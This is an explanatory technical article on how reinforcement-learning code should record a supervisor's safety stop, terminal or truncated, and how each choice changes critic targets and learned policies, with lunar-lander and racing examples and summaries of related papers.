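# Terminal or truncated: how reinforcement learning should record a safety stop

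## What does a learning system record when a person stops it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. When the agent controls a robot or a car, a person or an automatic monitor often supervises and stops any attempt that turns dangerous. The training code then has to record the last step of the interrupted attempt either as a true end or as a cut in the data.

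Suppose a simulated moon lander is close to the ground and still descending too fast, so a supervisor presses the emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tests this case with a fixed rule on descent speed and height in place of the supervisor. At each step, the agent picks an action, the simulator moves the lander, and the stop then either fires or does not. If it fires, the flight ends, and the code records the situation before the action, the action, the situation that followed, and a reward of −1 (a step without a stop earns 0). The record also needs a flag for whether and how the flight ended. Marking the stop means choosing between the two possible entries for that flag, terminal and truncated.

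### States, rewards and the critic

The lander comes from Gymnasium, a software library of practice tasks that the Farama Foundation maintains. According to the library's *Lunar Lander* page, eight numbers describe the craft at any moment: its horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle, its rate of turn, and a yes-or-no value for whether each leg is touching the ground. These numbers form the state, written s. The actions, written a, are engine commands. A transition is one recorded step, with its state, action, reward, next state and flags, and an episode is a whole attempt from start to finish.

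Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a rule for where episodes start, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor (explained below) and a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes an action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The lander's state therefore has to include its velocities. Two landers at the same position, one rising and one falling, will be in different places a moment later, but a state that recorded only position would be the same for both.

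The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. In the original game, the agent earns points for approaching the pad, slowing down and staying upright, and loses 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine fires. It gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. Pronovost and colleagues withheld this score from the agent because they wanted to study the case in which nobody can write down the true reward. Their agent had only the stops and a prior policy, which they had trained to imitate expert flights before the stops began.

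A good policy looks further ahead than the next reward. Its aim is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which each reward shrinks with its distance in time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Pronovost and colleagues set it to 0.99 for the lander. At that setting, a 100-point landing bonus 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 points at the current step.

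The return isn't known in advance, so learning algorithms work with the expected return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy afterward. The task and the policy determine both values, but the agent has to estimate them. The learned estimate, usually a neural network, is called the critic. Training shifts the policy toward actions with high estimated values, so errors in the critic lead the agent to behave wrongly.

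One way to train the critic is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards and compare the sum with the estimate. For a stopped flight the sum is incomplete, because the rewards after the stop never arrive. One-step methods update the estimate after each transition. They compute a target, the reward just received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, and move the old estimate part of the way toward it. Suppose the critic rates the current state at 40 and the next state at 50, and the step brings a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 50 = 51.5, so the estimate of 40 rises a little.

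This use of one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping, and it matters most at the end of an episode. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* page explains that the value of the final state lets the agent estimate how much discounted reward it could have obtained had the episode continued. The continuation value is the true expected amount of that reward, counted from the next state onward.

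Bootstrapping also carries errors backward. Each state's estimate depends on the estimate for the next state, so an error at the last step of a flight spreads, over repeated updates, to the states and actions that led there. The flag on a single transition can therefore change the critic's estimates for an approach to the ground, even at steps well before any stop.

### Crashes and time limits

A crash is a clear example of a terminal transition, a last step after which future reward is taken to be zero. The flight is over once the lander's body hits the moon, so there is no later reward to count. The theory treats such an ending as entry into a special state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. The 100-point penalty for the crash is part of the last step's reward, and the zero applies only to what comes after that step. Success can also be terminal, as when the lander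 comes to rest on the pad and its task is finished.

Driving research often handles collisions in the same way. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, describes the usual scheme, in which a collision ends the episode and the target for that step is the reward alone. The critic then learns the return only up to the first collision.

A time limit produces the other kind of ending, truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* task allows at most 1,000 steps per episode. A craft hovering at step 1,000 is still in ordinary flight, and the simulator could compute step 1,001. The last step is therefore a truncated transition, meaning that data collection stops but the next state keeps its estimated value. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives terminal states a value of zero, but not truncated ones.

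*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* separates time limits that are part of the environment from those that serve only to make learning easier. A match of fixed length really does end at the final whistle, and a side that is behind should play differently with a minute left than at half-time. An agent in such a task needs the remaining time among its inputs. Otherwise, the same state would have different futures depending on a clock the agent cannot observe, and the Markov property would not hold. When the limit only helps learning, the paper advises bootstrapping from the last state.

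The same doubt can arise about a boundary in space. The Farama Foundation's general guidance gives "a robot going out of bounds" as an example of truncation, but its *Lunar Lander* page lists leaving the visible area as a termination. The lander's physics don't change at the edge of the screen. The task's designer decides whether the edge is part of the task, and that decision determines the right flag.

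### Why a stop fits neither example

A stop is an intervention by a person or a safety monitor that ends the episode. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) describe a stop that an expert can trigger in real time, or that a program can trigger automatically after learning from recordings of the states an expert passes through. They used stops to speed up training. In their experiments, resetting after a stop made training up to about ten times faster but led to a slightly worse final policy. Unlike the lander of Pronovost and colleagues, their agent also had access to the task's reward.

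The emergency stop, or e-stop, is the simplest kind of stop because it carries only a yes-or-no signal. It marks a behaviour as unacceptable without showing what the agent should have done instead. The lander can learn to avoid stops by landing gently, but it can also learn to stay away from the ground altogether, which prevents stops just as well and never completes the task.

When a person stops the lander, it is still in the air with working engines, and all eight numbers of its state describe a normal moment of flight. It might have braked in time. Even if it was going to crash, it had not yet done so, and a critic that bootstraps from the next state can account for poor prospects with a low value estimate. The Farama Foundation's test for time limits is whether the last state could still have led to another one, and by that test the stop counts as a truncation.

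But a time limit ends the episode at step 1,000 however the policy behaves, whereas the stop came because of how the lander was flying. A different action a few steps earlier might have prevented it. Pronovost and colleagues express this dependence as a stop probability, φ(s,a), the chance that taking action a in state s triggers a stop. For their rule on descent speed, the probability is 1 inside a certain region of speeds and heights and 0 outside it. The stop resembles the crash in this respect, since the agent's own behaviour leads to both.

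| Ending | Could the flight have gone on? | Did the agent's behaviour bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No | Yes |
| Limit of 1,000 steps | Yes | No, the clock runs the same for every policy |
| Emergency stop | Yes | Yes, in the typical case |

The last recorded action is not always the one that triggered the stop. People react late, and Pronovost and colleagues imitated this by delaying the stop in some runs by a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 64. By the time the stop arrives, the lander may even have corrected its speed. The researchers also simulated false alarms, which are stops that the agent did nothing to trigger. A false alarm is much more like a time limit than a crash, because it provides no information about the policy and the data from the rest of the flight is lost.

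In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) consider a passenger who interrupts an autonomous driving agent because the ride is uncomfortable. They treat this observer as external to the task and non-Markovian, meaning that the chance of an interruption depends on more than the current state and action. A passenger may put up with one sharp turn but end the ride after the fifth, even if it was no sharper than the first. A formula such as φ(s,a) simplifies this behaviour, and the last transition alone may not explain the stop well.

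### Stops and takeovers

Many supervised robots don't need this kind of stop, because the supervisor can take the controls, steer the robot out of trouble and let the episode continue. HG-DAgger, a training method from 2019, uses these takeovers to teach the agent to copy what the person did while in control. Pronovost and colleagues note that the method makes no use of when the person decided to step in, although that decision is evidence about the behaviour just before it, so the agent can learn to correct mistakes without learning to avoid them.

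The important difference for the training record is that a takeover produces more data. The state in which the person stepped in is followed by more states, connected by the person's actions. Pronovost and colleagues point out that the code can add these steps to the data as ordinary transitions without an intervention. Because the person chose the actions, the learning method must be able to use another driver's experience. The episode continues, so the code doesn't have to mark it as terminal or truncated until it ends.

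After a stop there are no such steps. The record ends at the state the lander had just reached, and the code must still set the critic's target. If the stop is marked terminal, the target is only the reward for the stopped step, as it would be after a crash. If the stop is marked truncated, the target is that reward plus the discounted value the critic currently assigns to that state, as it would be if the recording had reached its time limit.

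## How does each marking change the critic's target?

Let r be the task's reward for the stopped step, e the penalty for the stop, and s′ the state that the lander had just reached. The targets are:

- terminal: r − e
- truncated: r − e + γV(s′)

Pronovost and colleagues use the same pair of targets without r, because their agent received no task reward. On a step without a stop, both markings give the ordinary target r + γV(s′), so they differ only on stopped steps.

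During training the agent meets the same state and action, or very similar ones, many times. Sometimes the stop fires and sometimes it doesn't, and the critic's estimate settles near the average of the targets. Write φ for the stop probability φ(s,a), set the penalty to 1, and let E[V(s′)] be the average value of the next state. Under terminal marking the average target is

φ(r − 1) + (1 − φ)(r + γE[V(s′)]).

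Under truncated marking, γE[V(s′)] appears in both parts of the sum. Collecting the terms gives:

- terminal: Q = r − φ + γ(1 − φ)E[V(s′)]
- truncated: Q = r − φ + γE[V(s′)]

The designer's penalty, which averages −φ, is the same in both lines. Terminal marking adds the factor 1 − φ, which works like a lower discount factor for any action that can trigger a stop. At φ = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.9801, and the agent's effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50.

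For a given V, the two lines differ by γφE[V(s′)]. When V is positive, this difference is an unstated penalty, because it lowers the value of risky actions although nobody wrote it into the reward. For a single stop, it is γV(s′). If the continuation value is 100 and the stated penalty is 1, the agent loses 100 in total from a stop. The unstated penalty remains even when e is zero, and Pronovost and colleagues saw the lander's policy shift toward avoiding stops with no stated penalty.

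The size of the unstated penalty also changes during training, because it depends on V, the critic's own estimate, which usually starts near zero and changes as the policy improves. *ReBound* calls the same effect the "hidden collision penalty" and describes it for a small car that hits a wall, recovers within seconds and drives on. The faster the car recovers, the more value the terminal target leaves out. On a simulated track, the return up to the first collision fell almost to zero just before impact, while the return that included driving after recovery fell by only about a third. The critic trained on terminal targets smoothed over the steep drop, so its estimates were poor close to the walls, where accuracy matters most for racing.

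Both formulas require the stop to be independent of the next state, given s and a. This condition fails when, for example, a supervisor reacts to a sudden gust. The unstated penalty is then γφ times the average value of the states in which stops occurred, which may be much lower than the overall average.

### A fast action and a slow one

Take a task with one state and two actions, γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per stop. The slow action earns 1 a step and never triggers a stop. The fast action earns 1.2 a step and triggers a stop 1% of the time. If the agent repeats one action forever, V is the same on both sides of the equation and ordinary algebra gives its value:

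- slow, either marking: V = 1 + 0.99V, so V = 100
- fast, truncated: V = 1.2 − 0.01 + 0.99V, so V = 1.19 / 0.01 = 119
- fast, terminal: V = 1.2 − 0.01 + 0.9801V, so V = 1.19 / 0.0199 ≈ 59.8

The agent chooses the fast action under truncated marking and the slow action under terminal marking, even though the rewards, the stops and the stated penalty are the same. The value under terminal marking is 59.8, so the unstated penalty is 0.99 × 59.8, or about 59.2 per stop. A designer who truncated the stops would have to raise the stated penalty from 1 to 60.2 to give the fast action the same value as under terminal marking.

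The marking also changes how often the fast action can trigger a stop and still come out ahead. With truncation, it stays ahead until it triggers a stop on 20% of steps, but with termination it loses its lead at 0.2%, or one stop in 500 steps. The fast action earns an extra 0.2 a step, and each stop subtracts 1 under truncation but 100 under termination, because termination ends a stream of reward worth 100.

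The agent's preference can flip during training because V changes. If the critic's estimate for the next state starts at 0, the targets under terminal marking are 1.19 on average for the fast action and 1 for the slow one, so the agent begins by going fast. Once the estimate passes about 19, the slow action has the higher average target. A designer who watched only the first part of training would see no sign of the unstated penalty.

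The discount factor matters just as much. At γ = 0.9, under terminal marking, the slow action is worth 10 and the fast action about 10.9, so the fast action has the higher value under both markings. The agent looks only about ten steps ahead, so it has much less future reward to lose.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the state after a stop is as good as any other, but real stops tend to come when something has gone wrong. If the states after stops are worth less than about 81 and the rest of the task is unchanged, the slow action also comes out ahead under truncation. A critic that overrates those states understates the loss from a stop, and the supervisor's intervention removes the data that would correct the error.

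In the racing car experiment, such an error did more harm than setting the continuation value to zero, as the terminal version does. One of the methods that *ReBound* compares treated each collision as a time-out and used the value of the state after recovery, as though recovery had taken a single step. On all three simulated tracks, its returns were lower than those of the terminal version, and all of its test drives ended in a collision, compared with 70% to 87% for the terminal version.

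### Targets that span several steps

Many algorithms add up several actual rewards before they bootstrap. The n-step return uses the next n rewards and then the critic's estimate, discounted by γⁿ. If a stop ends the episode after k steps, with k no larger than n, the sum has to end there:

- terminal: r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹(rₖ₋₁ − e)
- truncated: the same sum, plus γᵏV(sₖ)

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives the value of a state as the expected discounted reward up to the cut plus the discounted value of the state at the cut. The truncated target uses this identity, which is exact for the true values, so the error comes only from the critic's estimate of the last state's value.

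The marking directly changes only the stopped transition's target when the critic uses one-step targets, but it can change n targets when the critic uses n-step returns. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the state after the stop has a value of 100. For a state ten steps before the stopped transition, the two markings give returns that differ by 0.99¹¹ × 100, or about 89.5, if n is at least 11.

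Generalized advantage estimation blends returns of different lengths. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use it to calculate an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The calculation starts from the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds up the errors that follow:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

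The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later errors. At a stop, the last error is r − e − V(s) under terminal marking and r − e + γV(s′) − V(s) under truncated marking. The sum ends there in both cases, because the next row of data belongs to a new episode. With λ = 0.95 and V(s′) = 100, the choice of marking changes the advantage of an action ten steps before the stopped transition by about 53.6. Terminal marking therefore subtracts much of the missing value from the advantages of the actions that led up to a stop, even if most of them were sound.

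*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* reports that this estimator needed only one change, bootstrapping from the last non-terminal state. With that change, PPO trained a simulated one-legged robot in 200-step episodes, and the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. The test concerned time limits, so it supports the bootstrapping calculation but doesn't settle whether to mark a safety stop as terminal or truncated.

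### When the future has negative value

Replacing V with zero made stops worse in the examples so far, where V was positive, but it makes them better when V is negative. Designers often give a reward of −1 for every step when they want the agent to finish quickly. Suppose they do this and the agent has no way to finish soon. Carrying on forever then has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99. A stop on the next step, with an added penalty of 1, has a terminal target of −2 and a truncated target of −101. Under terminal marking the agent therefore gains by getting itself stopped, and the penalty would have to exceed 99 to make stopping worse than continuing.

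Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove the sign condition for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly and chooses the actions with the highest expected value. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, and they prove that for such an agent it is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value other than zero, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses the agent's behaviour. The zero follows from the absence of later rewards, so nobody has to write it into the code.

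The sign can also vary between states of a single task. Under the lander's original scoring, a craft falling too fast to recover is about to lose 100 points, so its value just before impact is close to −100. If a supervisor stops it there with a penalty of 1, the terminal target is about −1 and the truncated target about −100. Terminal marking then trains the critic to score an unrecoverable descent as a minor fault, which is accurate only while a supervisor is there to stop the craft.

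If the reward is 0 on ordinary steps and −1 at a stop, and the objective has no other term, values can never be positive, so termination penalizes a stop less than truncation does. A policy that triggers a stop on 1% of steps has a value of −1 under truncation and about −0.5 under termination. The values differ because a terminal stop can happen only once per episode, while the truncated value also includes the stops that would have followed if the flight had continued.

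A policy without stops still has the highest value, 0, under both markings, but the markings can rank policies differently when some stop is unavoidable. For example, one route triggers a stop immediately and none afterward, while another is safe for ten steps and then triggers a stop on every step. Under truncation, their values are −1 and about −90.4, so the first route ranks higher. Under termination, their values are −1 and about −0.9, so the second ranks higher, because only its first stop counts and that stop is discounted for arriving late. The lander's training objective also had a term for staying close to the prior policy, so this example, which includes only stop penalties, doesn't describe it.

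### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add a bonus for every step survived or subtract a cost for every step taken. If stops count as truncations and nothing else ends the task, a constant c added to every reward raises the value of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ). The ranking of policies stays the same. If stops are terminal, the agent collects the constant only until the first stop, so the effect depends on how often a policy triggers one. The fast and slow actions show the difference:

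| Constant added to every reward | Slow, either marking | Fast, truncated | Fast, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 200 | 219 | 110.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 119 | 59.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 19 | 9.5 |
| −2 | −100 | −81 | −40.7 |

Under truncation, the fast action leads by 19 in every row. Under termination, it trails by 90 in the top row and leads by 59 in the bottom row. The preference switches when the constant is about −0.81, so subtracting 1 from every reward to tidy the scale would make a cautious agent reckless.

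Truncating the stops protects the ranking only if the task has no other endings. The lander can still crash or land, and a bonus for every step makes hovering more attractive than either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged in tasks that never end or have a fixed length, but can change them when episodes vary in length. In the paper's grid example, each step toward a goal gives a reward of −1. If each step gives +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

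This creates a problem for systems that learn their reward from human judgments. In the common method that Knox and colleagues criticize, people compare pairs of recorded clips of equal length, and the program fits a reward under which the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that this constant can decide whether ending an episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to add transitions after the end that lead back to the same state with zero reward, which fixes where zero lies on the reward scale. Without such a reference point, training with terminal stops could produce an agent that seeks stops or one that avoids them, depending on a constant that human judgments did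 not influence.

The rule seems to conflict with a well-known 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns continuing tasks. It shows that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state, without changing the best policies. If Φ is constant, this expression equals the same number c at every step, so constant shifts are harmless in continuing tasks. For tasks with endings, the standard way to keep the guarantee is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state, which changes the adjustment at the last step from c to c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the designer would add 1 to every ordinary step and 100 to the last, so adding 1 throughout leaves the last step 99 short.

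*ReBound* tests shifted rewards in practice by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at every step, which keeps the critic's values small. In a continuing task, a fixed offset changes all values equally. When collisions were marked as terminal, the same procedure produced slow driving, at 0.59 metres per second on one track. Subtracting a fixed positive average should instead make driving bolder, because a collision then forfeits less future reward. However, the offset changed during training, so this reasoning doesn't directly apply.

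### A deliberately low value at the end

Training libraries commonly replace the missing value with zero, on the assumption that zero is uninformative. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) argues that zero is uninformative only if rewards average zero. With mostly positive rewards, zero is too low, and the agent keeps searching for other endings even after it has found a successful one. With mostly negative rewards, zero is too high, and the agent returns to the same ending even if it was a failure. Kobayashi considers the second error much more serious, because an agent that explores too much may still find a solution. The paper presents the problem as new, although Martin and colleagues had proved an idealized version of it seven years earlier.

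Kobayashi's remedy starts from the truncated target and subtracts a correction that is never negative:

r + γV(s′) − Ũ

The correction comes from a model in which the agent gradually moves into a final state that gives an unknown constant reward forever. A share ζ of the last state still behaves normally, and the rest has already reached the final state. Solving for the unknown reward gives a correction proportional to r − (1 − γ)V(s′). That expression can be negative, which would make the ending look better, so Kobayashi replaces it with an upper bound that is never negative.

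The bound grows with the gap in value between s and s′, and with the gap between V(s) and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the last reward forever. At γ = 0.99 and the default setting, the correction is roughly an eighth of the sum of the two gaps. When an agent reaches a time limit in steady motion, both gaps are close to zero and the target is almost the same as the ordinary truncated target.

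In the example with the fast and slow actions, this rule would make each stop reduce the value by about 12, compared with 1 under truncation and 60 under termination. The fast action would be worth about 108, still more than the slow one. The rule penalises a stop without discarding all future reward, but the size of the penalty comes from a heuristic and does not depend on how dangerous the stopped behaviour was.

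Kobayashi tested the rule on simulated tasks, shifting the rewards so that they were either always positive or always negative. Each setting had 12 training runs. One learning algorithm was based on PPO and the other on soft actor-critic (SAC), which also encourages the policy to keep some randomness. In a task that requires balancing a double pendulum, the average scores in one of the two simulators were:

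| Value used at the ending | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Critic's estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Critic's estimate minus Ũ | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

When the value at the ending was set to zero and the rewards were negative, both algorithms failed completely. Kobayashi describes this as a failure to find the best policy, assuming that shifting the rewards had left the best policy unchanged. Under the rule Knox and colleagues give, that assumption is wrong when episodes vary in length. If every step brings a negative reward and falling over ends the episode, letting the pendulum fall may well be the best policy for the shifted rewards. The algorithms may therefore have optimized properly, and the fault may lie in the combination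 of reward and marking.

The second row shows that bootstrapping at every ending can hurt performance. The PPO-based method used the critic's estimate of future reward after real failures as well as time limits, and it did badly even when rewards were positive.

Results were mixed on four harder tasks with sparse rewards or complex dynamics. The SAC-based algorithm had its highest average score on all four when it simply used the critic's estimate. The correction helped the PPO-based algorithm on a sparse version of pole balancing, with 725 points against 496 for zero, but zero did better on a task of spinning an object with a finger. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

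The last test, on a real robot, came closest to a safety stop. The robot hung from a bar and had to swing in a coordinated way, and its rewards were always negative. The episode ended whenever a motor drew more than 1 ampere, but the reward included no term for current and no penalty for the cut-off. Kobayashi ran each method three times. With the value at the ending set to zero, the robot learned to trigger the cut-off as quickly as possible. With the critic's estimate, it kept triggering the cut-off while trying to swing. Only the version with the correction learned the task. Since e was zero, plain truncation gave a stopped step the same kind of target as any other step, so the critic received no direct signal to avoid the cut-off.

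## Is a stop part of the environment or outside it?

The two targets show how each marking affects a policy, but not which marking describes the task correctly. Researchers first studied this problem for time limits, which are simpler than stops because they involve no supervisor. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) gives the best-known answer, which is that the correct marking depends on whether the limit belongs to the task or only to the training procedure.

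### Two kinds of time limit

Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a real time limit as a stack of copies of one environment, one for each time step. Every action moves the agent into the next copy, and the last copy leads only to a terminal state. The remaining time is therefore part of the state, and the agent needs it as an input.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 per step. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent without a clock can't do this, and if the episode lasts more than one step, its best policy is never to jump.

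Other limits exist only to give the agent varied experience. For these, Pardo and colleagues bootstrap from the last state, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The target is r + γV(s′), the same as for a truncated stop without a penalty, and it does not use the first state of the next episode.

Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on a small grid that shows both cases. One corner holds a goal worth 50 and the opposite corner a goal worth 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agents used Q-learning, which here keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each cell.

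The agent that observed the remaining time walked to the nearer goal if it had time to reach it and otherwise stood still, which is the best policy for a three-step game. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the 50-point goal, which is best if the game has no limit. The standard agent did not observe the time and treated the limit as terminal. It headed for the nearer goal even when it had no time to reach it, so its policy was wrong for both versions.

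The standard agent's error has the same form as the unstated penalty for a stop. For cells that aren't next to a goal, its values settle at

V(s) = −1 + (2/3)γ × (value of the best neighbouring cell),

because the limit cuts off one update in three. This is the formula for terminal marking with a stop probability of one third. Consider a cell two moves from the smaller goal and six from the larger. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiment, the formula rates the short route at 11.5 and the long one at 3.6. With bootstrapping the factor of 2/3 disappears, and the ratings become 17.8 and 41.7.

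### Longer tests and later practice

The same paper tested the method with PPO on simulated robots. Training episodes for the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker lasted 300 steps, and test episodes lasted up to a million. Bootstrapping at the limit clearly outperformed standard PPO, which was also trained with 1,000-step episodes for comparison. In a separate test, Hopper could observe the remaining time, and the 300-step limit was treated as part of the task. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance within the limit but would make it fall if the simulation continued.

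Another task had no natural end. A ball had to push a cube to a target, and each success brought a reward of 1 and a new target. Agents trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and were tested on how many targets they reached in 1,000 steps. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit did far better than standard PPO.

The last experiment concerned experience replay, in which the program stores old transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Zhang and Sutton had earlier found that a large buffer could seriously slow learning, even in a simple grid with a fixed start and goal. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result with a limit of 200 steps and 30 random seeds. When they bootstrapped at the limit, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

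They attribute the result to timeouts occurring in different places as the agent learns. Early in training, the agent wanders and runs out of time in cells that it later passes through quickly. If the code marks those timeouts as terminal, the replay buffer fills with terminations that the current policy would no longer reach. Bootstrapping at timeouts removes the problem because the target no longer depends on whether a timeout occurred.

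Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) confirmed the method's benefit in *Learning to Locomote*, repeating the comparison with a different algorithm and simulator and averaging over ten runs. The gains were largest for two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more easily than the others. They noted that researchers often overlook this detail or don't document it. By 2026 the method was routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "standard off-policy practice", and *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for training code, has separate rules for termination and truncation.

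*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead proposes running the simulation past the nominal limit until the ignored rewards are negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards after a cut total at most 100 in size, and 459 extra steps reduce the ignored part to less than 1. This method can't be used for a safety stop, because the extra steps are the ones the supervisor wanted to prevent.

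### Does the rule cover every early ending?

Pardo and colleagues write that their approach "is valid for any early termination causes". Their example is a training scheme that starts the agent close to its goal and gradually moves the starting point away. The code can end such an episode as soon as the agent enters a state it already knows well, and use that state's known value. But their conclusion limits the claim to causes "other than the environmental ones". Their claim therefore applies to a safety stop only if the supervisor is not part of the environment, which is the point in dispute.

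Their experiments also dealt only with step counters, which don't react to the agent's behaviour as a supervisor does. This difference matters less than one might expect, because the policy can still affect where a timeout happens. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that never leaves its first cell times out there once every T steps, where T is the length of the episode, while an agent that always leaves never times out there.

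The calculation works for both kinds of cut. Apart from the stated penalty, the truncated target is r + γV(s′) whether or not the stop fires, so its average over all recorded transitions from a given state and action does not depend on how often the supervisor intervenes. This also holds for multi-step returns if the decision to stop uses only what has happened so far and the state contains everything relevant to the future.

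A human supervisor can violate that last condition. Suppose a driver sees ice that the car's sensors can't detect, and stops the car each time. Only episodes without ice continue past that point. The critic learns the value of the next state from those episodes, so its estimate is too high for the stopped ones. A step counter can't select episodes in this way, so the time-limit experiments provide no evidence about this kind of error.

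*Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to cuts that depend on the agent's behaviour. In it, a robot alternates between two policies, one that performs the task and one that brings the robot back to a starting position. The method tends to switch early when the robot is already good at reaching its current goal, so it spends more time on what it hasn't learned. If the code marked each switch as terminal, the values for one policy would depend on the actions of the other and on both switching rules. The method bootstraps at every switch to keep the targets consistent.

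The switching rule makes switches most likely in the states the robot handles best, so marking them as terminal would lower the values of those states most. A safety stop, by contrast, usually comes when the robot is doing badly. In both cases, the critic would learn values that depend on when a person or system tends to end the episode.

In the racing experiment in *ReBound*, treating collisions as time-outs gave worse results than treating them as terminal. The time-out version bootstrapped from the state after recovery, whereas partial-episode bootstrapping uses the state the agent has just reached, before anyone moves it. The worse results are therefore evidence against ignoring the recovery time, but the experiment didn't test a critic that bootstraps from the moment of impact.

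### How terminal marking changes the transition probabilities

The case for treating the supervisor as external rests on the transition probabilities. Write T(s′|s,a) for the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. (This T is a function, unlike the episode length above.) Terminal marking replaces it with a new function:

- T′(s′|s,a) = (1 − φ(s,a)) T(s′|s,a) for every ordinary next state s′
- T′(end|s,a) = φ(s,a)

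Here "end" is the same absorbing state that follows a crash, where the reward is always zero. With these probabilities, the usual definition of value gives the terminal formula derived earlier, including its factor of 1 − φ. The unstated penalty is therefore accurate if a stopped lander earns no further reward, and is an error only if the policy is meant for an environment where it does.

Pronovost and colleagues argue that truncation is correct because the simulator moves the lander before the stop can fire. The next state in a stopped record is therefore a real result of the lander's physics, and terminal marking discards it. They want the stop to change the policy through its penalty of −1 while leaving the dynamics unchanged. Their proofs also require unchanged dynamics, as does residual Q-learning, the method they use to adjust the prior policy.

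The argument also applies to other learning methods. The function T describes the craft's mass, its engines and the pull of gravity, which engineers can measure once and rely on for a long time. φ describes how a person reacts, and that changes when a new supervisor takes over, when someone gets tired, or when people come to trust the machine. Under the fixed-dynamics assumption, the transition probabilities don't change with the presence or habits of the person who stops the agent. Truncation keeps this assumption, while marking the stop as terminal breaks it.

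### Two supervisors, one machine

In their main lander experiments, Pronovost and colleagues simulated supervisors of different strictness. Each supervisor had a threshold of 5, 3 or 1 and stopped the lander when the value of the lander's action was below that of the best available action by more than the threshold. Only the strictest supervisor would stop the lander for an action that fell short by 2.

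The lander makes the same mistake and reaches the same state under all three supervisors. Suppose that this action brings no immediate task reward, that a stop adds a penalty of 1, and that the next state has a value of 50. If a stop is marked as terminal, the target is −1 with the strictest supervisor and 49.5 with the other two. If it is marked as a truncation, the targets are 48.5 and 49.5.

The earlier task with a fast and a slow action shows how this affects the policy. The slow action is still worth 100, but the value of the fast one depends on who is watching:

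| Supervisor | Share of fast steps stopped | Fast, terminal | Fast, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 59.8 | 119 |
| Lenient | 0.1% | 109.1 | 119.9 |
| None | 0% | 120 | 120 |

The agent chooses the fast action in all three cases when stops are recorded as truncations, but when they are recorded as terminations it chooses the slow action under the strict supervisor. Changing the supervisor can then reverse the agent's choice. Fatigue can do the same, because a strict supervisor who misses nine out of ten stops ends up stopping the agent as rarely as the lenient one does.

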